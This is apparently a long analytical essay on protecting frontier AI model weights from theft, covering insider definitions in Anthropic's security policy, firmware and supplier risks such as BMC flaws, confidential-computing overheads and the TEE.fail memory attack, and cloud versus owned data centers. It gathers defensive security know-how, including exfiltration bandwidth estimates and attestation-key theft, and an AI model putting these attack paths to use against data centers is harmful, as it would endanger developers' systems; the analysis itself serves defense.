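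The dispute was about who counts as an insider. Habryka and the people he had consulted took the word to mean Anthropic's employees and, at most, its contractors. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, read it more broadly, as people with authorized access. He agreed with Clinton that the threat was out of scope, and doubted that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had teams whose job was to steal from their partners. At this level of AI capability, he was more worried about terrorists working alone or in small groups.

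Habryka guessed that the broader reading would put 2,000 to 3,000 people outside the promise, whereas he had expected 50 to 100. He gave no breakdown for either number. Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights. He added that Anthropic's own staff would outnumber the partners' employees in this category.

Habryka was counting everyone who could get to the machines, in person or by logging in, whereas Karnofsky was counting the people Anthropic allows to handle the weights. A repair technician is near the weights but has no authority to open them, and someone with permission to use the weights may be unable to copy them to another machine. Karnofsky acknowledged that the policy referred to access to "systems that process model weights", and that even after asking around he did not know why it used that wording.

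His explanation solved one problem for Anthropic but created another, because if only authorized people are insiders, a provider's technicians and most of its managers count as ordinary attackers, and Anthropic's promise to keep them out still applies. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic did keep them out, but he said he was not responsible for the decision and did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought it unlikely. By then he had lowered his estimate of how many people had both the opportunity and the motive, from his earlier figure to hundreds or perhaps only tens.

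Another participant objected that standing beside a server does not give anyone access to its contents, and pointed to Nitro, a system Amazon designed to stop its own staff from reading customers' data. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections.

Habryka's guess of 2,000 to 3,000 people is weak evidence for the objection because it has no published basis and includes many people who may be unable to do anything useful. His argument about executives is stronger because it holds even if the number is tiny. The managers of a data center company can change its guards' instructions, reassign its technicians and decide who reviews the logs, and a developer of any size has to rely on them not to. They are deterred mainly by how much they would lose if caught. One participant in a parallel argument on social media noted that the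 theft would be a serious crime and could permanently damage a company like Microsoft. That is probably why even Habryka's estimate was only 6%.

### What Anthropic's policy covers now

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but in its February 2026 risk report it again said that its protections for ASL-3 models do not cover sophisticated insiders, whom it defined as before. It did not explain there whether a provider's employees count as insiders, so the ambiguity Habryka complained about remains. If they do, the promise does not cover anyone at the provider with lasting access to the right systems. If they don't, an attack by such a person falls under physical attacks or compromise of cloud infrastructure, both of which Anthropic listed among the attacks its security program addresses.

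The ten controls Anthropic highlighted mostly concern its own staff and accounts. For example, a second employee must approve requests for access to the weights, only approved software can run on employees' devices, and people with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. A few, such as limits on outgoing bandwidth and technical blocks on saving weights to cloud storage outside Anthropic's security perimeter, also restrict outsiders. None specifically covers a provider's technicians or guards, although Anthropic may have private arrangements for them.

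As rud.is recounts, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that it still does not meet the standard of stopping sophisticated insiders and states with new attack methods, and said that no other frontier developer does either. It also expects its attack surface to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security is not equally mature. This is close to the objection's second premise, but Anthropic was describing growth across several providers, which is different from adding racks to a site it already uses.

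The current edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8. Its recommendations for the whole industry go further than Anthropic's own protections. One of them, as summarized by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), is that theft of weights should not significantly increase the risk of catastrophe even if malicious insiders have high levels of access. A developer that achieved this would have much less to fear from the people in its data centers, whichever company employed them.

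### From serving to training

Habryka's headcount is for copies of Claude that serve customers, so it should not be applied to training. A training run can fit on one campus, so far fewer technicians and managers come near it. The provider's role can also be more limited. The cloud companies sell access to Claude themselves, so some of their software staff have a reason to work with the systems that run it. A provider that only rents out a training cluster has less reason to involve its staff in the customer's software.

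In other respects training is more exposed. A model in service runs fairly settled software on many separate groups of machines, so an operator can usually deal with a fault by restarting one group. In training, a single fault can stall tens of thousands of chips, which puts pressure on the developer to let the cloud operator's or chip vendor's engineers investigate quickly. The training site also holds checkpoints, training code and often the data, so a thief would have more to take. The provider knows where to find this material because one customer occupies the same halls for months.

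The argument about executives applies fully to training. Colossus 2 is an awkward case because Anthropic shares it with SpaceX's own AI business. A SpaceX executive has at least as much reason as an Amazon executive to want a rival's weights, and SpaceX controls the building that whatever Anthropic runs there depends on. This would be just as true if Anthropic had 50 employees.

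## Hardware, firmware and building equipment from outside suppliers

The companies that design, build and ship a server choose the software that runs on it before the developer's own, and a change they make can last as long as the machine. Their employees could therefore be useful to a thief, even though they do most of their work before the developer's data reaches the server and never see the weights. The third premise holds for suppliers if such a change would help somebody read the weights and get them out of the building.

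### From chip design to updates

A typical server passes through these hands:

| Step | Who could alter the server | What they would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The designer's engineers and the companies that license circuits to it | A weakness in every chip of that model, possibly one that no update can remove |
| Chip manufacture | Factory staff with access to the production process | A similar weakness, though a much harder one to insert unnoticed |
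| Board assembly | Contract manufacturers and parts suppliers | An extra or swapped part in a batch of servers |
| Firmware (software stored on the device's own chips) | Programmers at the firmware supplier or the server maker | Control of every server that runs the code |
| Shipping | Carriers, warehouse staff and customs officials | Control of a few chosen servers |
| Installation | Installers and network engineers | A way in for later, such as an unchanged factory password |
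| Updates in service | Anyone who can approve or distribute the supplier's updates | New code on machines that may already hold the weights |

Attackers usually have to choose between reaching many machines and picking the right ones. A corrupt engineer at a chip designer could weaken a whole product line, but the chips would take years to reach customers, and the engineer could not choose which customers got them. Someone who opens a crate in a warehouse can choose the victim but can tamper only with the equipment in that crate. Updates are the most attractive point of attack because the machines are already running, the attacker can find out whose they are, and the operators themselves install the altered code.

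Suppliers digitally sign their updates so that a server can reject code that did not come from its maker, but these checks sometimes fail. In 2025 the security company Binarly found two flaws in Supermicro servers that let an attacker install malicious firmware despite the checks. One existed because Supermicro had not fully patched an earlier flaw, according to heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards*, which reported no evidence of attacks at the time.

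An attacker who has altered a server still has to steal the model. A single server usually holds only part of a frontier model, so the attacker would do better to use the server to reach the model's checkpoints, which training servers need some access to anyway.

The copy then has to leave the site. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report that draws on 21 experts, names the management network as one possible way out. Management ports commonly run at 1 gigabit per second. At that speed, the 1.3 terabytes of DeepSeek-V3's weights would take about three hours to copy. If the operator caps the management network's outside connection at 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes 12 days. A developer that relies on limited bandwidth to slow thieves therefore has to limit this network as well as the one that carries its data.

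### Software beneath the operating system

The BMC, the extra computer on a server's mainboard, runs independently of the operating system. Administrators can use it to restart the server, change its boot settings and install new firmware. Boot firmware, now usually UEFI, is the code the main processor runs first to prepare the hardware and load the operating system.

An attacker who controls either of these can change what happens before the operating system starts, so security software inside the operating system starts too late to prevent it. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk may not remove the attacker's code, because it can be stored in a memory chip on the motherboard.

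This alone would not let the attacker read the weights. The BMC normally cannot read the accelerators' memory directly, so the attacker would probably use it to restart the server with altered software. An unexplained restart might attract attention on a small system, but at the rate Meta recorded, a cluster of 100,000 chips has an unexpected interruption about every half hour, so one more would hardly stand out. Confidential computing is supposed to keep the weights unreadable even after such an attack, although researchers have found ways around some versions of it.

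One flaw can affect a huge number of machines because many manufacturers start from the same code. AMI, a firmware supplier, makes BMC software for millions of devices, including ones from Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Nvidia. Supermicro, Google, Intel and Nvidia use code from OpenBMC, an open-source alternative, in at least some products. Servers within a cluster are even more alike, since operators prefer to use the same hardware and settings across thousands of machines.

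The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats firmware as one of the most significant threats to AI data centers. In July 2026 it published a draft guide, SP 800-239, written by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, that works through 14 groups of threats and challenges. Several mostly concern models in service, such as malicious prompts. Among those that matter more for training are:

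- tampered hardware and software from suppliers
- flaws in BMCs and boot firmware
- accelerators that keep one customer's data in memory when the next customer arrives
- insiders, and attacks on the links between data centers

A developer that has halls to itself for months faces little risk from leftover data until it returns the chips. Exclusive use offers less protection against compromised BMCs and boot firmware, because the cloud operator still manages the machines.

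The draft's stated scope is the computing environment. It leaves the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a separate NIST effort, though it includes short passages on suppliers and insiders. A data center could therefore follow all the draft's advice and still have most of the problems described in this section. The draft gives no estimate of how likely any of the attacks are.

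### Two recent flaws

In March 2025 the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's BMC software that let an attacker skip the login if they could reach the management interface over a network. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* lists HPE, Asus, Asrock and Lenovo as makers of servers confirmed to be affected. Nvidia also uses AMI's software but was not on that list.

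AMI released a fix the same month. Each server maker then had to adapt it for its own products, and each operator had to install it. On June 25, three months later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* notes that it was the first BMC flaw on the list. CISA's notice doesn't name the attackers or victims, so it is evidence that attackers target BMCs, but not that anyone has used one to steal a model.

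The other flaw had been in EDK II, the open-source code behind most servers' boot firmware, for 16 years. It could let an attacker run code before the operating system loads, but only on a server that is starting up over a network. Data centers often start servers this way so that administrators can install or restore machines without visiting each one. Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, adds that the attacker has only a few moments during startup and must tailor the attack to the hardware. In a well-run cluster, the attacker would also need to be on the internal network already, so the flaw would help them go further after breaking in.

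Researchers at Anthropic and Google found the EDK II flaw and had agreed to keep it private until January 2027. In September 2026, however, AMI published a proposed fix that revealed where the mistake was. According to Clubic's *Une faille critique vieille de 16 ans menace des serveurs*, the EDK II project added the fix to its code on October 15 and issued a warning about a week later. No attacks were known when TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* was published, but the article predicted that most servers would remain unpatched for months.

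In August 2026 HD Moore, co-founder of the security company runZero, presented 123 BMC vulnerabilities across eight vendors, most of them still unpatched. Kerner reports in *Out of band, out of mind* that, by Moore's estimate, an intruder could now get into about one in three BMCs on companies' internal networks without cracking a password, up from roughly 12% before his findings. The estimate is based on runZero's customers, whose networks may be much less well secured than a frontier cluster's, and runZero sells tools for finding such problems. Still, a bribed administrator or a hacker with a stolen account would start from the internal network. Keeping BMCs on a separate, restricted network reduces the damage even when no patch exists.

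### Power and cooling

A building's power and cooling equipment has its own suppliers and software. Operators monitor it remotely, and ITPro's *Cybersecurity Guidance for Data Center Power and Cooling Infrastructure Systems* notes that the monitoring networks often extend to outside cloud services. The equipment's makers may also keep remote access for maintenance. In October 2026, attackers got into refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature, forcing the affected shops to throw away food. *Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, uses the case to warn data center owners.

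An attacker who controls the cooling can force the chips to shut down, and may be able to damage them, but can't read a model's weights from a cooling pump. Training can resume from the last checkpoint once the site is working again. At the estimated cost of Grok 4's run ($490 million, or $4.9 million a day over 100 days), a two-day stoppage would waste roughly $10 million of computing. Wrecked chips could cost far more and take months to replace. These losses are serious, but they don't count against the small-team advantage, which is a claim about theft rather than sabotage.

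Building equipment can help a thief indirectly. If its controls share a network with the servers, someone who breaks into one may be able to move to the other, so WilmerHale advises operators to separate them and to switch off vendors' remote access by default. Emergencies also bring in outside technicians when everyone is in a hurry. IAPS warns that attackers could plant backdoors in cables, cooling equipment or power systems before installation. Such risks are a reason to include air conditioners in the supply chain, as RAND does at SL3.

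Firmware flaws can be used for theft or sabotage. According to Eclypsium, someone exploiting the AMI flaw could have made whole groups of servers reboot endlessly or damaged them by changing their voltage. A spy with the same access would avoid both, since either would ruin a theft in progress.

### Ten times the chips, much the same suppliers

Clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 chips both need a chip vendor, a server maker, BMC and boot firmware, network switches, storage, power equipment and cooling. The owner of the larger cluster might add a second server maker to get enough machines in time, but it won't have ten times as many suppliers. With eight chips to a server, it will have 12,500 servers instead of 1,250, and roughly ten times as many deliveries.

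Cluster size affects these two kinds of exposure differently. A flaw in the BMC software affects every server in either cluster, so the larger one offers little extra opportunity to an attacker who knows about it. The risk of tampering with individual machines grows with the number of servers. If, for illustration, each server independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of arriving with a hidden modification, the chance that at least one arrives modified is 1.2% for the smaller cluster and 12% for the larger. An attacker targeting a particular company doesn't rely on chance in this way, but more deliveries still give it more opportunities to tamper.

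Inspection helps much more against widespread tampering than against a single altered machine. Suppose the larger cluster's owner inspects 100 of its 12,500 servers at random and can always recognize a modified one. If 1% of the servers are modified, the owner has about a 63% chance of finding at least one. If only one is modified, the chance is 0.8%. A firmware supplier's backdoor would be on every server in the sample, but it would be hard to recognize.

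The objection overstates how much exposure to suppliers depends on frontier scale. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips and would still have depended on a chip designer, server makers and firmware suppliers. Training at the frontier requires more deliveries and produces a model valuable enough to justify a rare, expensive attack.

The danger depends on whether an attacker can succeed by breaking one supplier, so the number of suppliers is a poor measure of it. A second server maker gives the attacker another way in, but a second supplier can also add protection. The draft SL5 standard calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites, so that an attacker has to defeat both.

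### Exposure that large laboratories share

Outside suppliers do not make a small team worse off than a large one, because large laboratories buy much the same equipment. A backdoor in an Nvidia chip or a mistake in AMI's firmware endangers a company of 5,000 as much as a company of 50, so it is no reason to prefer the larger one. A defender of small teams can make this point, but it does not answer the weak reading of the objection.

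Companies that share a supplier also benefit from other people's work on the security of its products. The Anthropic and Google researchers who found the EDK II flaw helped every company whose servers use that code, including companies with no firmware experts. Suppliers' customers also look for flaws. NVIDIA's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in a widely used BMC firmware package without access to its source code. A supplier with millions of devices in use has a commercial reason to fix the flaws that outside researchers report.

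That incentive has limits. IAPS argues that private companies underinvest in security because others bear part of the cost of a breach, and that defenses are weakest where several vendors share responsibility. The slow progress of the AMI and EDK II fixes from supplier to server maker to operator fits this argument well. Some problems remain unfixed. A weakness in IPMI, an old but common standard for controlling BMCs, has been listed in the public vulnerability database since 2013, and Dell says no patch exists because the fault is in the standard itself.

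Careless installation makes the IPMI weakness worse. A scan in May 2026 found 24,650 BMCs on the public internet that gave out information useful for guessing their passwords, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026). Some belonged to GPU rental companies that had never changed the factory passwords. The best-run clusters would not appear in the scan, but it does show that two developers with identical servers can have very different exposure, depending on who set the servers up.

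### What a buyer can demand

Large customers may get safer hardware because they can ask for it. The draft SL5 standard tells developers to write security features into their contracts for accelerators, including protected memory and the ability to prove which software a chip is running. But chip designers have to include these features before they send the design to the factory, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that a developer cannot gain influence over a vendor's plans retroactively. A start-up that places its first big order today is mostly choosing among chips whose designs are already final.

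A company of 50 people with a frontier-sized cluster is still a large customer. New Carlisle cost about $50,000 for each H100's worth of computing power, including buildings, so a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s would cost around $5 billion at the same rate. A supplier will listen to a customer spending that much, however few people it employs. If the developer rents its compute, the provider places the order and has most of the influence over suppliers.

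Some demands need only a good contract. WilmerHale recommends that buyers require suppliers to disclose where equipment comes from, list its components, authenticate updates and allow audits and tests. Thiergart and colleagues want the main supplier's security obligations to also bind its subcontractors, and they ask developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. A small company could hire specialists for much of this. Enforcing the terms several layers down the supply chain is harder, because somebody has to visit factories and read the reports, and a 50-person company has few people to spare.

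When a large customer persuades a chip vendor to change a design, other customers tend to get the change too, because vendors prefer to sell everyone the same product. A small developer can therefore benefit from protections that it was too late to request or had too little influence to request. It is less likely to get a feature that only it wants.

The biggest developers can also design their own chips. Google already does, and Guo and Tomlinson note that model developers increasingly do the same. This gives them control over security features, but they still need outside factories, boards and firmware. They also need engineers to design the chips, so a company of 50 would soon grow past that size, and each added engineer is another person a thief could bribe.

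## Whether encryption and isolation can shut the operators out

The number of people who run a data center matters much less if they cannot read the weights. A developer could accept that a frontier run involves thousands of chips, technicians and suppliers and still reject premise 3, which is about what those outsiders can reach.

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but the chips have to decrypt them before training can use them, and anyone who controls the server while they are decrypted can copy them from its memory. Confidential computing is a group of hardware features meant to prevent this. The processor sets aside an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and blocks access by the server's operator, including administrators with full rights over the rest of the machine.

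The developer also has to verify that a remote server has these features switched on. It does this through attestation, a cryptographic proof of which hardware and software the server is running.

### The weights' route through one training step

Suppose a developer resumes a run from a checkpoint on a rented server with eight Nvidia accelerators. With confidential computing switched on, the weights take this route:

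1. The provider's storage holds the checkpoint in encrypted form. The developer keeps the key on its own system elsewhere.
2. The server's main processor starts a confidential virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer inside the server. The processor encrypts its memory, so the operator's software can stop it but can't read it.
3. The processor and the accelerators produce signed reports on themselves and their software. The signatures depend on secrets that the manufacturers built into the chips.
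4. The developer's key system compares these reports with a list of approved hardware and software. If they match, it sends the key to the virtual machine.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the checkpoint, encrypts it again with temporary keys that it shares with the accelerators, and sends each accelerator its part.
6. The accelerators decrypt their parts, process a batch of data and exchange results over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. On the newest chips, this traffic is unreadable on the way. Anything bound for another server leaves the protected area, so the developer's software has to encrypt it first.
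7. The accelerators update their weights. At the next checkpoint, the virtual machine encrypts the weights before they reach the storage servers.

The weights are readable in two places along this route, the virtual machine and the accelerators. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of Nvidia's system by IBM and Ohio State University, explains that an accelerator needs the data in plain form in its memory to work on it. Isolation and packaging, rather than encryption, protect the data there. The memory sits in the same sealed package as the chip, and anyone who tried to open the package and tap the connections would probably destroy it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) differs from this account in describing the weights as encrypted even in the accelerator's memory.

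The order of steps 3 and 4 weakens many of the firmware attacks that worry NIST. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia assumes an attacker may already control the server's boot firmware, operating system and BMC. If the attacker uses the BMC to restart the server with an altered virtual machine, the new report won't match the developer's list, and the key never arrives. The attacker can still stop the run, since neither Nvidia nor the processor makers promise to keep the machine available.

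### Whom the developer still has to trust

Nvidia's Hopper accelerators, which include the H100, and their Blackwell successors cannot shut the operators out on their own. The server also needs an Intel or AMD processor with its own isolation features, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). *C8s* (2026), a design for running protected software on many servers, calls the main processor the "trust anchor" for attestation. A developer therefore relies on at least two chip makers, and on everyone at those companies who could misuse the signing keys or slip a flaw into the firmware.

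Outsiders can do little to check the chip makers' work. Nvidia has published some of the driver code but keeps most of the rest closed, so Gu and colleagues had to piece together the design from patents, talks and experiments. They also reported several security findings to Nvidia.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, explains that AMD's model treats the cloud company as untrusted when it runs the software but trusted when it houses the running hardware, even though the same company usually does both. A provider's administrator with full software rights is untrusted, and so is a technician who handles a server that is switched off. But the model assumes that a technician with the right equipment beside a running server will not attack it.

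The developer also has to trust its own code. Attestation proves which program the server loaded, so it won't catch an approved program that mistakenly writes the weights to an unprotected file. Thiergart and colleagues point out that an attacker could also combine individually approved operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. They know of no current commercial accelerator with a mechanism to prevent this. One of the two remedies they suggest is to run only larger blocks of code whose operations someone has checked together.

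Confidential computing moves part of the exposure from the cloud provider to the developer. Anyone who can edit the list of approved software, or order the key system to release a key, can get the weights without access to the data center, so that person should work for the developer. Where confidential computing works, it therefore makes having a small team more valuable. But it also requires engineers who can keep the approved list current as the training code constantly changes. If a 50-person company leaves that job to its cloud provider, the provider keeps much of the control that the company was trying to remove.

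### Amazon's Nitro

Amazon restricts its own staff differently, through Nitro, the system behind most of its cloud servers. Nitro moves networking, storage and management onto cards that Amazon designs, and the main board runs only a thin layer of Amazon software with no administrator login. Amazon calls the result "no operator access". Its employees can manage a server only through a fixed set of commands, which require authorization and are logged. Amazon says none of these commands lets them read a customer's memory or encrypted storage.

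The security consultancy NCC Group reviewed these claims at Amazon's request and reported in 2023 that it had found no gaps in the design that would undermine them. This is useful evidence because the reviewers could question details that Amazon doesn't publish. But they reviewed the architecture, so they could show that Amazon had designed no command for reading customers' data, but not that every server in a particular building runs the approved software on untampered hardware. NCC Group also finished its review before Amazon released Trainium2, so its findings may not apply to servers built around that chip.

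Nitro sharply reduces the number of Amazon employees who could look at the weights during their normal work, but the developer still has to trust Amazon, which designs the cards, signs their software and guards the data centers. A curious engineer could not get around the system alone, but senior managers who wanted a customer's weights could order changes to all of these. Habryka raised this case against Anthropic's promises. Confidential computing could at least divide that power between Amazon and Nvidia when Nvidia's chips run in an Amazon building, but not when the chips are Amazon's own accelerators, because Amazon is then both the provider and the chip maker.

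### From one server to a training cluster

Most published work on protecting large models is about inference, or running a finished model. In 2025 Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a paper on confidential inference, a design in which only verified environments can decrypt customers' prompts and the model's weights. The paper covers principles and risks for serving a model, so it is not evidence that anyone trains a frontier model this way.

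Inference can also be protected with little loss of output. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with and without protection on a single server with eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. Protection reduced output by about 1 to 3% when the server was well configured. With poorly suited software, the loss was 30 to 40%, mostly because the protected chips kept waiting for the main processor. Nvidia, which sells the chips, also reports minimal overheads for inference.

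These figures matter for training because the machines that generate attempts in reinforcement learning are doing inference. The overhead is lowest for long outputs. In one series of tests it fell from 14% for 256-token answers to about 1% for 2,048-token ones, and a reasoning model's attempts are often longer than that. Sending out new weights after each update takes more time, because the protected channel into each accelerator carries only about 10 gigabytes per second. At that rate, a server with eight accelerators would need about 17 seconds to load DeepSeek-V3's 1.3 terabytes.

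The machines that update the weights pay more, because they exchange far more data. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied data parallelism on up to four protected accelerators and found enormous slowdowns. Asad and Grunseid's later results on B200s are much better:

| Study | Accelerators | Model | Time per training step, compared with no protection |
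|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 4 | Average of several models | 8.7 times |
| Lee and colleagues | 4 | GPT-2-XL | 41.6 times, or 3 times after tuning |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 | 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 1.13 times |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 | 41 billion weights, 8-bit numbers | 1.24 times |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 | About 43 billion weights, only some active for each token | 1.11 times |

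In Lee and colleagues' tests, the training software sent the gradients as many small messages, and the accelerators had to encrypt, decrypt and check every one. Combining them into larger messages removed most of the delay. Asad and Grunseid found that protection did not slow the calculations themselves and that all of the slowdown came from encrypted traffic between the chips. The two studies used different models and divided the work differently, so the improvement cannot be attributed to newer chips alone.

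A 13% slowdown would add about $64 million to the cost of a training run as expensive as Grok 4's, a little less than the earlier estimate for leaving broken servers unrepaired. A rich company with 50 employees could afford both.

But these tests stop at eight accelerators, and a frontier run needs tens of thousands. Lee and colleagues warn that the number of encrypted exchanges in their setup grows in proportion to the number of accelerators. A more immediate obstacle is the network between servers. According to *The Life of a Token* (2026), training clusters commonly use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read an accelerator's memory without going through the main processor. Asad and Grunseid report that turning on protection blocks this direct access. Data must instead go from the accelerator to its processor, across the network to the next processor, and then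 to the other accelerator, passing through the 10-gigabyte channel at both ends.

None of these studies measured the slowdown on a large run, but it can be estimated roughly. Suppose a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 is split across 64 accelerators, and many such groups train in parallel. Each accelerator has about 21 gigabytes of gradients and typically has to send about twice that much to combine them with the other groups' results. This takes about 0.8 seconds over a direct connection of 400 gigabits per second, and at least 4 seconds through the protected channel. If each step also needs 10 seconds of calculation, and none of the communication overlaps with it, the run takes about 30% longer. Good software would overlap some of the two and reduce the slowdown, while smaller batches would increase it.

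Many existing clusters may be unable to run the procedure above. Nvidia lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace, the main processor in its GB200 racks, and as supported for Grace's successor, Vera. Nvidia's accelerators rely on the processor for their protected mode, so a GB200 rack apparently cannot run the procedure, even though its Blackwell chips have the required features. Nvidia describes this rack design as the basis of many of today's largest AI deployments. The older H100 servers have a protected mode for all eight accelerators, which Nvidia calls Protected PCIe, but Gu and colleagues note that it leaves the NVLink traffic unencrypted.

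Vera Rubin, which Nvidia announced in January 2026, should remove some of these limits. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among the 72 accelerators and 36 processors in a rack. But a frontier run needs many racks. In one low-precision format, Nvidia rates a Rubin chip at 3.5 times the training speed of a Blackwell chip. Even if that held throughout the example run, which needs 58,000 GB200s, the developer would need about 16,600 Rubin chips, or 230 racks. Nvidia promises security across the full rack, but its InfiniBand and Ethernet products connect one rack to the next. A newer standard, TDISP, could bring network cards inside the protected area and restore the fast connection between servers, but Asad and Grunseid's test system didn't support it yet.

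A developer can protect the generators in reinforcement learning with little overhead and a single training server with moderate overhead. Published evidence doesn't yet show that it can protect a full frontier run.

### What someone with physical access can do

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small private company disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the isolation features of Intel's and AMD's latest server processors. The attacker has to open the server and attach a small device to its memory. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report that the attacker must also control the server's operating system. The same report gives the time needed as three minutes, while a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, gives it as 15. Either would fit into a repair visit.

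The equipment for TEE.fail costs under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. Two similar attacks disclosed shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail works on the current type, DDR5. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected. Asad and Grunseid's test server used a Xeon 6, so the attack applies to the setup that produced the encouraging speed results.

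The worst damage is to attestation. The researchers recovered the secret keys that processors use to sign their reports, and with those keys they could make unprotected Nvidia accelerators pass as protected ones. A developer's key system would receive a report that matched its list and send the key, so the attacker would not need to break into the accelerator.

A developer can limit the loss. It could release keys only to machines it has registered, so a signing key from another company's server would be useless. It could also give each server the key to only its own part of the checkpoint. An attacker would then need to compromise every server in a group to collect the whole model, or eight servers for a model split across 64 accelerators. Both measures make the developer's key system more complicated, and neither stops an attack on a registered server.

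The processor makers do not plan to fix this. Intel repeated that it considers such physical attacks out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for providing no mitigations. A software update probably couldn't fix the weakness anyway, because it lies in how the processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce the damage, explains that correcting it requires new hardware.

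Researchers have found other flaws in Intel's and AMD's isolation that firmware updates can fix. Attestation lets a developer refuse to send keys to machines with old firmware. This doesn't help against TEE.fail, which worked on fully updated servers.

People disagree about how much physical attacks matter in a large data center. *TEE Anchor* notes that the attacker has to install a device in the machine, so servers in tightly guarded buildings are much safer. Schneier's response to this kind of reassurance is that secure enclaves, another name for TEEs, are supposed to protect against exactly this threat. *TEE Anchor* is right about strangers, who have little chance of reaching a server at Abilene, but Schneier's objection holds for technicians. A large cluster's daily repairs give them many legitimate reasons to open a machine, and an escort might miss one unfamiliar part. The technician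 would also need control of the operating system, which probably means having an accomplice among the cloud operator's administrators.

The provider already has both kinds of access, so confidential computing protects least against the party that could most easily attack the machine.

Thiergart and colleagues reach a similar judgment in the draft SL5 standard. They object that Blackwell chips rely on the main processor's protected environment, instead of the accelerator's own controls, to isolate memory and check code, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. At SL5, they want accelerators that resist tampering, decrypt the weights only internally, and deny the server access to their memory whatever software the server runs. Such a chip would make TEE.fail much less useful, because the weights would never be readable in the main processor. Ascend-CC, a research design from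 2024, excludes the main processor in this way, but no accelerator on the market meets all these requirements.

Others in the field also see this work as unfinished. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth.

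### Technicians, criminals and states

These tools work well against a curious technician if the developer can use them. A technician who takes a disk from the storage room gets an encrypted checkpoint, and one who logs in to the BMC can restart a server but not read what was on it. In the invented example of the two companies, shrinking the team removed 90% of the exposure when the average outsider was a hundredth as useful to a thief as an employee. If encryption makes the average outsider a thousandth as useful, the 50,000 outsiders count as 50 employees, and shrinking the team removes 98%.

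A criminal group would normally start remotely, with a stolen password or a flaw in the operator's software. Confidential computing blocks the most direct use of either, because even full control of the operator's software doesn't reveal the weights. The group would probably then target the developer's staff, approved code or key system, and a team of 50 offers fewer targets than one of 5,000. It could easily afford the equipment for a physical attack. Recruiting a technician and an administrator at the same site would be harder, especially under two-person rules, so the group might well choose an easier victim.

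A state with help inside the building is harder to stop. It can recruit or place several people, wait months for a suitable repair, and look for undiscovered flaws in the chips. It may also be able to compel the chip maker or the provider to cooperate, if either is within its reach. Intel and AMD don't promise protection against the physical part of this attack, so a developer that wants to stop it has to rely on the building and the people in it. This is the argument for purpose-built secure facilities. Premise 3 still holds against this attacker, and having fewer researchers helps only if they would have been an easier way in for the state.

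## Renting, sharing or building a data center with a small team

A developer that cannot encrypt its whole training run can still choose who controls the building and the machines. It can rent machines from a large or specialized cloud company, put its own servers in someone else's data center, or own the entire site. Each step toward ownership removes some outsiders, but the developer then has to do their work itself.

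### Four ways to get a cluster

Large cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out accelerators together with storage, networks and management software. Specialized GPU clouds such as CoreWeave mainly rent out accelerators, often as whole servers on which the customer installs most of the software. In colocation, the developer buys the servers, and a building operator supplies the space, power, cooling and guards. A developer that owns its data center controls the building as well as the servers.

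| Arrangement | Who controls the building | Who controls the machines | Who holds the encryption keys | What the developer can inspect | Extra staff it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud | The provider or its landlord | The provider | The developer, but it must release them to the provider's machines | Its own software and logs, and the provider's audit reports | 5 to 10 |
| Specialized GPU cloud | Often a landlord | The provider | As above | As above, sometimes more by negotiation | 10 to 20 |
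| Colocation | The building operator | The developer | The developer | Its own machines, and the building as far as the contract allows | About 50 |
| Owned site | The developer | The developer | The developer | Everything except the inner workings of suppliers' products | About 120 |

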